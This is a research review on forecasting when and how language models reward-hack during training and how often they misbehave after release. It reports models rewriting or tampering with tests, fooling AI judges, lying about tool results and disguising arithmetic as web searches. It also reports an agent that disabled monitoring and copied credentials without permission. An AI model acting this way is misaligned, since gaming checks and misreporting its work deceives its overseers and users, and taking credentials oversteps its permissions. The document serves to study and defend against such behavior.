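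Later experiments with language models have mostly found gradual changes, as in the scaling laws of Gao and colleagues. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes six kinds of reward hacking that emerged gradually during training, at very different times. Because there was no clear moment of onset, the researchers computed onset times with 12 pairs of thresholds and reported the range. These results don't contradict the earlier ones, because the rubric experiments followed policies through training, whereas Pan and colleagues mainly compared agents of different sizes. An exploit that spreads gradually in one model could still be absent from a smaller one.

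Exploitation can also decline before it becomes dominant. *From Rebound to Remedy*, a 2026 paper, studied coding models that could rewrite the tests used to grade them. For about ten training steps, the models tried to rewrite the tests but earned no reward. They then wrote real solutions until around step 25, when they went back to hacking and succeeded. A forecaster who fitted a trend to steps 10 to 25 would have expected the hacking to die out. However, the paper reports the same three phases for two models with five random seeds each, so someone who had seen one full run could have predicted the others. One run may not be a good guide to a new setup, because *SimHack* (2026) shows that the same starting policy can start hacking at very different points in training under different training recipes.

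The kind of exploit may also change during optimization. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, policies tend to begin by exploiting surface features such as length and flattery, then move on to fabricated reasoning, manipulating the judge, and eventually tampering with tests or logs as optimization intensifies. A curve of average gold reward could look smooth through all of these stages.

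### Rare errors that a KL limit misses

Developers often limit a policy's KL divergence from its starting point, assuming that a policy that stays close can't go far wrong. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this assumption can fail when the proxy reward equals the true reward plus a heavy-tailed error. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

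Suppose the starting policy produces an error larger than t with probability q. Consider a new policy that does so with probability a = 1/t and otherwise behaves as before. These errors add roughly 1 to the average proxy reward, since each is worth at least t and occurs one time in t. The KL divergence from the starting policy is

a log(a/q) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − q))

The table compares a light tail, q = e^(−t), with a heavy one, q = e^(−√t).

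| Error size t | How often it occurs | KL with light tail (nats) | KL with heavy tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.94 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.009 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.001 |

Gaining one unit of proxy reward takes about 1 nat of KL divergence with the light tail, however large the errors are, but with the heavy tail the KL divergence needed shrinks toward zero as the errors become larger and rarer. The policy can gain 100 units with equally little KL divergence by making each error 100 times as common and choosing a large enough t. So the proxy reward can rise without limit while almost every response stays the same and the true reward barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the optimization only fails to achieve anything and need not cause harm. On a plot against √KL, such a policy would appear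 next to its starting point, and someone reading a few thousand of its responses would probably never see the exploit.

Light-tailed errors are much safer because limiting the divergence also limits how much they can add to the proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty can raise the true reward as high as the developer likes.

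Researchers tested two open reward models on random text and on responses from a chat model, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models scored unusually highly. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in average reward, with a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it can't rule out heavier tails elsewhere.

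If reward models have light tails, the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on the true reward. In one of their examples, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy makes errors only on responses within one standard deviation of average quality. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But the highest scores go to middling responses with lucky errors, so selecting ever harder on the proxy never gets average quality above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because the better middling responses need less luck.)

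Bounding the reward is a simple way to prevent heavy tails. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) keeps the reward between 0 and 1 and attributes the stability of training to this bound. Kwa and colleagues warn that a bound can be harmful when the true reward is heavy-tailed. For instance, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid enormous losses.

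*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends limiting the Rényi divergence instead of the KL divergence. Unlike the KL divergence, the Rényi divergence of order 2 averages how much more likely each response has become before taking the logarithm, so a rare response that has become vastly more likely counts for much more. For the three heavy-tailed policies in the table, the order-2 divergence is about 1.2, 82 and 972 nats, so a limit of 10 nats would rule out the last two. Zhang and colleagues prove that a Rényi limit bounds the reward for a broad class of heavy tails, including this one. In their experiments, it also kept proxy and gold rewards better aligned than a KL limit did.

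### Predicting catastrophe without naming its cause

We can even predict a catastrophe without predicting what form it will take. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent that knows its environment and chooses whatever policy maximizes a fixed proxy reward. The reward is consequentialist, meaning it depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent reaches them.

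Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold v, on a scale where the true reward ranges from −1 to 1. They set v between the values of two outcomes. In the first, a robot controlled by an untrained network probably falls over and does little harm. In the second, a superintelligent robot that maximizes a randomly chosen reward function might rearrange the world into something nobody wants.

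Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the true reward that the proxy must contain to keep the expected true reward at or above v:

information ≥ D(v‖u) / p

Here u is the expected true reward from maximizing an uninformed reward function, plus half a standard deviation. D(v‖u) is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability v and one with probability u. The last quantity, p, is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the chance, averaged over the environments the agent might face, that a capable agent could bring it about.

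If v = 0.5 and u = 0.01, D(v‖u) is 2.3 bits. If even the most attainable outcome has only a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two responses supplies at most one bit, so the 300,000 comparisons in the largest dataset of Aouad and colleagues would not be enough. (A reward model built on a language model also draws on what that model learned from human text, so comparisons aren't its only source.)

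Marklund and colleagues explain the formula with a special case in which they divide the possible outcomes at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designer doesn't know which, so the proxy has to rank a good outcome first in enough of the groups to do well on average. That takes about 2.3 bits per group, and information about one group doesn't help with any other.

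The theorem doesn't identify any particular failure. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that manages software for a power grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. The agent might loosen the limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then modify the simulator so that its code still passes. The designer could forbid either trick once she had thought of it, and the paper says that "No single bad outcome is inevitable." But there are too many possible failures to exclude them all in advance.

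The theorem concerns the expected reward, although Aouad and colleagues describe it as a prediction of catastrophe with high probability. If v is 0.5 and the expected reward is 0.45, the agent might fall slightly short of v in every environment, or it might score 0.9 in half of them and 0 in the rest.

The assumption that true rewards are independent across outcomes is the easiest to dispute. Under this assumption, an agent that learns a blackout is bad learns nothing about a blackout that lasts a minute longer. To allow for some generalization, Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to clusters of outcomes that share the same reward, where p is the attainability of a whole cluster. They argue that p would remain tiny because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. But a cluster could be as broad as "the grid keeps running," which a capable agent might achieve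 in 90% of environments. One such cluster would reduce the bound in the example from 2.3 million bits to 2.6 bits. The bound therefore depends heavily on how broadly an agent can generalize from what people tell it they want.

The theorem also assumes that what people value is independent of what is attainable. Evolution gives some reason to doubt this. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) points out that people want oxygen because they evolved on a planet that has it.

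That later paper also changes the definition of catastrophe. It measures the difference in value between the world if nobody deploys the agent and a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. In the computer game Minecraft, for example, the simple course of events could be replacing a carefully built city with random blocks. The severity of a catastrophe is the fraction of this difference in value that the agent destroys. A robot that knocks over a vase does some harm, but the fraction it destroys is close to zero.

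A third assumption is that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. Developers who collect new comparisons during training already violate this assumption. An earlier paper, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), proves that under certain conditions, endlessly optimizing an incomplete proxy drives the true value arbitrarily low. It also shows that letting the designer update the proxy over time can lead to better results. Marklund and colleagues also expect continual feedback to help, but leave open when it would be enough to avert catastrophe.

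Finally, the agent must optimize the proxy fully. Developers usually stop training early or penalize divergence, and a deployed model with fixed parameters may not be maximizing anything. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information the designer can supply, some proxy combined with a sufficiently strong KL penalty does better than uninformed behavior. This holds as long as some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. The proof doesn't specify how strong the penalty should be.

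## How to forecast when exploitation takes over and which exploit wins

To predict a specific exploit, a developer needs information about her particular policy and judge. A policy trained against an AI judge can pick up a bad pattern only if it sometimes produces the pattern and the judge sometimes accepts it. Lyu and colleagues measure both rates before training and multiply them to get the pattern's exposure. They predict that the policy will first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure.

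### Measuring exposure

Lyu and colleagues measure how often a judge accepts a pattern by submitting a typical example of it as the answer to 471 math problems. They measure how often the policy produces the pattern by sampling 16 responses to each of 250 problems. Each training step uses 256 responses, so multiplying the exposure by 256 gives the number of rewards the pattern receives per step at the start.

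Suppose a policy writes a lone opening brace in 4% of its responses, and the judge accepts 60% of them. With 256 responses per step, the brace is rewarded 256 × 0.04 × 0.60, or about 6.1, times per step. If the policy also writes "Thought process:" in 1% of its responses and the judge accepts 95% of those, that pattern is rewarded about 2.4 times per step. The brace should win because it is rewarded two and a half times as often, even though an audit of the judge alone would flag "Thought process:" as the worse flaw.

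The policy in these experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, almost never produced such patterns by itself. Only 19 of 174,760 responses contained any of the 14 on the list, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have given fewer than 0.03 rewards per step. The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on its own correct answers, some of which they replaced with examples of the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and they rotated these doses across three versions of the policy. This separated how often the policy produced a pattern from how often a judge accepted it, so they could test the two factors against each other.

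### Which pattern won

The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps each, with seven judges. The policy took up an exploit in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first exploit was the pattern with the highest exposure. The first exploit was the pattern the judge accepted most often in only 6 of those runs, and the pattern the policy produced most often in 2. In 5 runs it was neither.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether the policy would exploit it. Fine-tuning one judge raised its balanced accuracy on the policy's normal responses from 93.3% to 97.9%, but the fine-tuned judge also accepted a lone brace as an answer on 63% of problems, up from 13%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one run.

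The 12 successes are weaker evidence than they look, because the runs started from only three policies. Lyu and colleagues added ten runs with predictions recorded beforehand. Four of these repeated an earlier run with one pattern rejected by rule, as a developer would do to patch a flaw. Exposure correctly predicted the new winner in three of the four. In the fourth, the predicted winner was a fake system notice, which the judge accepted 30% of the time. But the judge accepted 26% of the policy's responses overall, so the notice had little advantage over an average response and never spread.

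In the other six runs, they planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs for which exposure and one of the simpler measures predicted different winners. Exposure predicted the correct winner in all six runs. The table shows one run from each of the three settings.

| Run | Planted pattern | Produced | Accepted | Rewards per step | Predicted onset | Actual onset |
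|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Boast about "advanced algorithms" | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | 82 | 60 |
| 1 | Empty claim of a proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | – | never |
| 2 | Lone brace | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | 62 | 40 |
| 2 | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | – | 50 |
| 3 | Empty claim of a proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | 84 | 60 |
| 3 | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | – | never |

A forecast based only on the judge would have been wrong about which exploit won in runs 1 and 2, and one based only on the policy would have been wrong in run 3.

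### When it takes over

Exposure also gives a date. In the main runs, the winner's onset followed

onset step ≈ 281 / (rewards per step)^1.03

which is close to simple inverse proportion. A likely explanation is that a pattern has to collect a certain number of rewards before it spreads. The exploited patterns had earned between 234 and 804 by the time they reached onset. For the brace in the earlier example, the formula gives a step in the low 40s, with a 90% window from about 23 to 81. Windows computed this way contained the onset in all nine of the later runs where exposure had named the right winner. The six runs with two planted patterns all came early, though, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

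Whether exploitation starts at all depends on how hard the training problems are. Every case occurred on problems that the base policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. On problems it had solved five to seven times, even patterns earning 9.4 rewards per step went nowhere. This probably follows from the training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares the eight responses to each problem with one another. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If the judge gives 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and accepts a share q of the group, an accepted response gets an advantage of

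√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

When the judge accepts one response in eight, that response gets an advantage of 2.5. When it accepts six, each gets only 0.5. On hard problems an accepted exploit is often the only success in its group, so the policy learns a lot from it. (The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, which might account for some of the contrast.)

Other work also links hacking to task difficulty. *CATCH* (Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a testbed for coding models with deliberate loopholes, reports that the emergence of hacking depends on the model's initial propensity and on how difficult it is to earn reward. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) gave five finished models text games and a file system that contained the solution and some buggy source code. Most of the models cheated more as the games got harder, for example when Wordle allowed fewer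 guesses. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on office-style tasks with shortcuts available. Models that almost never took the shortcuts on standard tasks did so more often on harder versions.

The developer also has to measure propensity in the environment where she will train. Across all the games Roth and colleagues used, GLM-5.1 read its opponent's secret prompt in 60% of trials but opened a hidden solution file in only 10%. Grok 4.1 Fast opened the solution file in 56% of trials and never tampered with an opponent's prompt.

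Exposure is a poor predictor of what happens after the first takeover. In run 2 of the table, "Thought process:" reached onset ten steps after the brace and had replaced it by step 300. The winner was replaced in three of the four runs where it had the lower acceptance rate. Early in training, any pattern that the judge accepts more often than the average response will spread. Once the winner fills most of the responses, the average rises to the winner's acceptance rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often than the winner can spread. In all six runs that had a later takeover, the new pattern had a higher acceptance rate than the winner. A developer could use acceptance rates to guess the successor, but only if the policy still produces it. In run 1, the empty claim of a proof had the higher acceptance rate but had vanished from the responses, so the boast kept its lead.

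The type of exploit affects the timing too. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, policies exploited biases toward a particular tone or vocabulary early and a bias toward self-praise later. The researchers link the timing to how closely each bias was entangled with the task.

### Simulating a training recipe

Lyu and colleagues kept the training recipe almost the same throughout. The order of the training problems, the number of responses per problem and the learning rate are also up to the developer, and they can greatly change when hacking begins. *SimHack* reports 325 runs with 33 combinations of model and recipe, all on programming problems with a known loophole. In most runs, the policy could write its own test function for the grader to run. In the rest, it could hard-code the answers to the examples in the prompt. *SimHack*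 defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses are hacks, a much higher bar than the 5-point rise that Lyu and colleagues used.

How often a policy hacks before training can be a misleading predictor of when exploitation takes over. In one comparison, a policy with a higher initial hacking rate took longer to reach onset. Onset also depends on the training recipe. Sampling more responses per problem tended to make it earlier, presumably because the policy found rare hacks sooner. Putting easy problems first also tended to make onset earlier, possibly because it left the hard problems, where honest solutions are scarce, for the end. Initial frequency can also be a misleading predictor of which exploit wins. In the hard-coding environment, hard-coding was initially much rarer than ordinary faulty code that happened to pass the examples, but it eventually dominated.

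The researchers therefore built a simulator. For every training problem, it stores the probability that the policy will solve the problem honestly, hack it or do something else. Each simulated step then has three parts:

1. The simulator takes the next batch of problems in the recipe's order and draws responses at random from the stored probabilities.
2. It scores each response relative to the others for the same problem, as GRPO does.
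3. It updates the probabilities for all problems, including those outside the batch, because learning to hack one problem can make the policy more likely to hack another.

The researchers fitted the strength of these influences to ten training runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then forecast eight training recipes for a model with 4 billion. For the larger model, they needed only samples from before training. They simulated each recipe 100 times and compared the results with ten real runs.

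The median forecast was off by 11.3% on average, and the predicted order of the recipes had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the real order. Using five real runs of a recipe to predict the other five did worse, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. Onset varies so much between runs that the median of five is a noisy estimate, whereas simulating many runs takes very little compute. Both averages include one recipe with an error of exactly zero, probably because no run reached onset and the evaluation recorded the final step instead. Without that recipe, the errors rise to 12.9% and 26.9%.

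Simulated runs take little compute, so a developer can use them to choose a recipe. The researchers designed several problem orders by hand, picked the four with the best simulated results and trained on them. On average, training could run 96.6% longer before onset than with four standard orders. The share of honest, correct solutions before onset was also 4.7% higher in relative terms. The ten small reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, and a single run of the larger model took about 49, so the method saves compute overall if it lets a developer avoid at least three of the larger runs.

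The simulator can forecast only the kinds of hacking that appear in the reference runs and that a detector can recognize. If the larger model could find an exploit that the smaller one could not, as happened when Pan and colleagues increased the size of their traffic agents, the reference runs would not include it. The simulator also puts all hacks into one category, so it predicts when hacking will dominate but not which hack will.

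### Looking for warning signs during the run

Forecasts can also draw on the training run. Beigi and colleagues looked for signs that a policy has learned how to cheat before it cheats often. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on tests with three built-in exploits: an object that counts as equal to anything, a command that ends the test process early, and a configuration file that changes how the tests run.

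At regular checkpoints, the model answered questions about a fixed set of programs that passed the flawed tests but failed the complete ones. The questions were whether each program solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and what gap in the tests it exploited. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score, short for proxy reward internalization and mechanistic exploitation, is the share of programs for which all three answers earned at least 4.

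The three abilities appeared in order. The model's score for judging correctness passed 0.25 around step 27, its score for predicting the tests around step 47, and its score for reasoning about exploits around step 103. The hack rate did not stay above 25% until about step 164. The combined score reached 0.35 around step 124, which would have given about 40 steps of warning. However, Beigi and colleagues call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, so they had not set it as an alarm before the run.

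The PRIME score and the hack rate both rise during training, so a better test is whether the score improves a forecast based on the current hack rate. Beigi and colleagues compared checkpoints at which fewer than 5% of responses were hacks. Twenty steps later, the hack rate was 37% for those with high scores and 5% for those with low ones. Checkpoints with low scores that were already hacking 15% to 30% of the time reached only 25%, so the current hack rate alone would have ranked them above the high-scoring checkpoints that went on to hack more.

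Interpreting the PRIME score requires knowing whether the current reward can be exploited. When the researchers switched a hacking model to the complete tests, its hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, but its score stayed near 0.73. After they brought back the flawed tests, sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. So hacking isn't necessarily imminent when the score is high, because the current reward may give no opening for it, and a model that rarely hacks may still be able to.

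The method can also track individual exploits. When Beigi and colleagues blocked two of the three exploits, the model's reasoning about the remaining one improved 12 to 17 steps before the model began using it more. This is weak evidence that the method can predict which of several exploits will win, because only one still earned reward.

### Auditing the checker before training

The easiest place to look for exploits is the program or model that assigns the reward. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generates wrong answers of known types and records which ones a checker accepts and a stricter version rejects. A deliberately buggy math checker accepted 83% of the wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut this to 23%, and tightening the numerical tolerance cut it to zero. In 94 of 100 trials, a simple search through a fixed pool of answer templates found a wrong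 answer that the buggy checker accepted within two tries. Math-Verify, a real open-source checker, accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray's rules counted as wrong. All ten gave the right value in running text without marking it as the final answer, so a more lenient developer might accept them too.

Those exploits were easy to predict because Ray had inserted the bugs. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied flaws already present in a widely used set of programming problems. Each problem comes with about three tests, and another project had written about a hundred more. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and, among the programs that passed the original tests, calculated the share that failed the extra ones. Zhang had preregistered a prediction that this leakiness would show where training rewarded bad programs.

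Leakiness predicted the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests, with rank correlations of 0.80, 0.81 and 0.70 in three model families. On problems that the audit had flagged, 46% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the rest. About half of these failures were real bugs, and most of the others came from faults in the extra tests.

However, the policy never learned to exploit the weak tests. The share of false passes was as high in the first steps as at step 400, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes. On new problems, the policy trained on the weak tests scored only 0.2 percentage points below one trained on the extra tests, and Zhang could rule out a gap above 0.75 points. The advantage formula helps to explain this, because a right program and a wrong one get the same reward when both pass, so training does not favor the wrong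 one. Zhang's audit therefore predicted that existing errors would persist, which is easier than predicting which new exploit a policy will amplify.

### Repeating the search

An audit or a training run is one draw from a random process, and a second one may turn up different exploits. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how much runs differ by asking language models to write patches for 49 software problems that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. Each patch was checked by running it alongside the real fix. Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 28, 29 and 28 problems in three runs, so the total from one run would have predicted the next almost exactly.

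The lists overlapped less than you would expect from the totals. The three runs together found 35 vulnerable problems. Of these, 21 turned up in all three runs, 8 in two and 6 in only one, so even the best run missed six. A better attacker also finds more. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, had found only 11. Anyone reporting a clean result therefore has to name the attacker and the number of runs, and even then the result can't show that the tests are sound.

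Repeated training runs can find the same few exploits and still miss most of those that exist. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained agents to score against the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. They wanted to find weaknesses that players might exploit. Across 20 runs with different random seeds, the agents settled on only two strategies, a snapshot from the left of the goal in nine runs and a backhand from the right in eleven.

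This is a very favorable case for forecasting because the chance of discovery was concentrated on two strategies, which makes one run a good guide to the next. A forecaster who had seen a few runs could have listed both strategies and correctly predicted that every other run would find one of them, but could have done little better than chance at predicting which one.

Yet the goalie had many other weaknesses. Fuchs and colleagues next trained agents one after another and gave each no reward for repeating an earlier strategy, which they defined as the same type of shot from within two meters of the same spot. Ten rounds produced the original two strategies and eight more. The other eight had been available all along, but ordinary training had never settled on them because the favorites paid better. When the researchers showed the results of their first search to the game's developers, six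 of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found. (Some of the others may be legitimate ways to score, which the method can't decide.)

This matters when a developer fixes the exploits she knows about. If she had repaired the goalie's two main weaknesses, the next agents would have moved on to an exploit that had not appeared in any of the 20 runs. Lyu and colleagues saw the same thing on a smaller scale. When they masked a winning pattern, another took over, and exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later.

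Even the search for new strategies was incomplete. Fuchs and colleagues ran it twice, and each search found at least one strategy that the other missed. They warn that a fix hasn't been proven to work just because the exploit doesn't reappear. They stopped the longer search after 30 rounds. Only 3 of the last 11 rounds had found anything useful, which suggests diminishing returns, but new strategies were still appearing.

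Some agents learned to score without taking a shot. These goals did not fit the researchers' categories, which defined a strategy by its type of shot and its position, and the software failed to record them until the researchers fixed it.

### What a list leaves out

These results show that it is sometimes possible to predict which exploit a policy will find. But in nearly all of the successful forecasts, someone had already seen the exploit or built it into the test. Lyu and colleagues took 13 of their 14 patterns from one earlier study and the last from another. Beigi and colleagues built their three exploits into the tests, and the *SimHack* researchers had watched a smaller model use the same loophole.

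A list of exploits made for one kind of training may not carry over to another. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of agents on 147 environments, and their paper, *Avalon-M1*, describes five kinds of reward hack, including leaked references and lookup tables. Knowing the 14 patterns that fool AI judges would not have helped predict these.

Detectors, like lists, can miss exploits they weren't designed to cover. Thaman sorted exploits into six categories with automatic rules, then read 50 of the runs that the rules had passed as clean. None contained an exploit, but a sample of 50 can't rule out exploits in up to about 6% of such runs. Thaman also notes that future models may use strategies that the rules don't cover.

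An audit can miss an exploit that is on the list if the policy rarely produces it. If a pattern appears once in 10,000 responses, the 4,000 samples in the audit by Lyu and colleagues will probably contain no example, but a 300-step run, which produces 76,800 responses, would contain about eight. They calculate that a pattern absent from all 4,000 samples can earn at most 0.19 rewards per step at the start, too few to matter in a run of that length. In a longer run, such a pattern could take over around step 1,500, if their timing formula held that far outside its tested range. A developer planning a longer run needs a proportionally larger sample, or some way to make the policy produce rare behavior more often.

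The experiments also leave out the case that would matter most to her, in which a policy discovers an exploit that nobody planted in its judge or training data and then amplifies it. Zhang's experiment comes closest. It used natural flaws, an unmodified policy and a prediction fixed in advance, but the exploitation never grew. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation grow and predicted which exploit would win, but they had first taught the policy the patterns.

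## How to forecast failure rates at deployment and the chance of an unlisted failure

Once training ends, the model stops changing, and the developer wants to know how often it will misbehave when people use it. She can sample from it as often as she likes, so she can estimate a failure's rate fairly directly if she has a detector for it and it is common enough to show up in testing. For rarer failures she has to extrapolate. For kinds of failure that nobody has listed, she can only estimate the chance that one will turn up.

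### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The direct approach is to test the new model on real conversations that users have already had. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. A language model then checks the replies for each kind of misbehavior on a list. If 20 replies in 100,000 contain harassment, OpenAI forecasts a rate of 20 per 100,000 after release. After release, it runs the same checks on the model's real replies and compares the results with the forecast.

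Noticing that it is being tested could change a model's behavior, and real conversations also make this harder to notice. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from ordinary use, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. It labeled at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests.

They forecast rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Their 20-item list had 11 kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, and 9 other behaviors, such as lying about what a tool returned.

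Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on March 6, 2026, and replaced it on April 20 after making the simulation more realistic. GPT-5.4 was public by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21. Afterward they corrected two errors, both of which had made the comparison more favorable to their method. The table shows six of the final forecasts, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

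| Behavior | GPT-5.2 rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual GPT-5.4 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, across the three releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 and the tail forecasts by roughly a factor of ten. But the worst GPT-5.4 forecast, for calculator hacking, was too low by a factor of 21, and the next worst, for extremism, by a factor of 3.5.

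For a release decision, it may be enough to know whether a behavior will become more or less common. OpenAI's usual test for disallowed content uses difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases across the three releases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Replaying conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those cases, and the difficult prompts predicted it in 7.

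That gap somewhat overstates the advantage of replaying. Three of the 13 cases concern extremism, where the difficult prompts produced no violations from any model and so could not predict the direction of change. Without those three, replaying is right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. If we also include small changes, the counts are 20 and 16 out of 27. Only four of the 13 cases come from the blind forecasts for GPT-5.4, though replaying got all four right.

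It takes less work to forecast that every failure rate will be the same as the previous model's. The simulation was closer than this forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviors in GPT-5.4, but its average score was slightly worse, and the registered test did not support the claim that it was more accurate (p = 0.66). A few common behaviors determined the average. The simulation's gain on lying about tools roughly offset its loss on fabricated facts, and its loss on calculator hacking made its average worse.

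Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 cases where the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Choosing these cases partly favors the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that factor in each of them, and the developer can't know beforehand which rates will change that much. Still, she mostly wants a warning of large changes, which a forecast of no change never gives. The simulation correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple.

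To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 redo its own conversations. The users' messages were the same, so any difference from its real rates had to come from the simulated environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that their sampling software differed from the software that serves ChatGPT, and they have since fixed the difference.

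The remaining error comes from changes in what people ask. It was small here, but these models were closely related and had much the same users. A new tool or a much more capable model could change how people use ChatGPT, which would make old conversations less useful for forecasting failure rates.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 Thinking, which OpenAI released in November 2025, used its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. No list of misbehavior included this habit, which OpenAI named calculator hacking and classifies as reward hacking. No misaligned behavior in the three releases had a higher rate than calculator hacking in GPT-5.1.

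Williams and colleagues later checked whether they could have found calculator hacking before release. They had GPT-5.1 continue conversations that users had held with GPT-5, and ran an automated audit that looks for new kinds of misbehavior in the replies. They report that the audit would have found it, but call this limited evidence of what the audit can detect. They already knew what the problem was, and a behavior this common is easy to detect.

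A developer can sometimes discover a new exploit by giving a new model old prompts. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had recent models continue about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.1 used the calculator trick about as often there as it did with real users. The people in those conversations were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the exploit did not depend on anything new in what users asked.

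By March 2026, calculator hacking was a listed failure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, called it "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations." The behavior now had a detector and a history, which should have made its rate easier to forecast than its first appearance. But Williams and colleagues forecast that the rate would fall to about a sixth of its GPT-5.2 level, and it tripled. The simulated environment seems to have been the main cause of the error.

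OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reported no calculator hacking in a simulation of the largest GPT-5.6 model, Sol. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the earlier simulation had badly underestimated the same behavior. OpenAI had since improved the simulation, which reproduced GPT-5.5's known rates of misaligned behavior with a median error of a factor of 1.5. But because of these improvements, OpenAI could not fairly score its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.4 remained the only release with blind forecasts and a published score.

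### Replaying the work of agents

Sessions in which an agent edits files and runs commands are harder to replay than chatbot conversations. The files and websites the agent used may have changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model imitate the tools. This model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and read-only versions of network services.

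To test the imitation, they showed another model a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. The simulated session fooled the judge 11.6% of the time with none of the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, about the 50% expected from guessing.

Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used this method on its employees' coding sessions and forecast that Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling monitoring or getting around security controls. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when its employees used the model. In one case, Sol searched hidden caches for stored credentials and copied them to another machine without permission.

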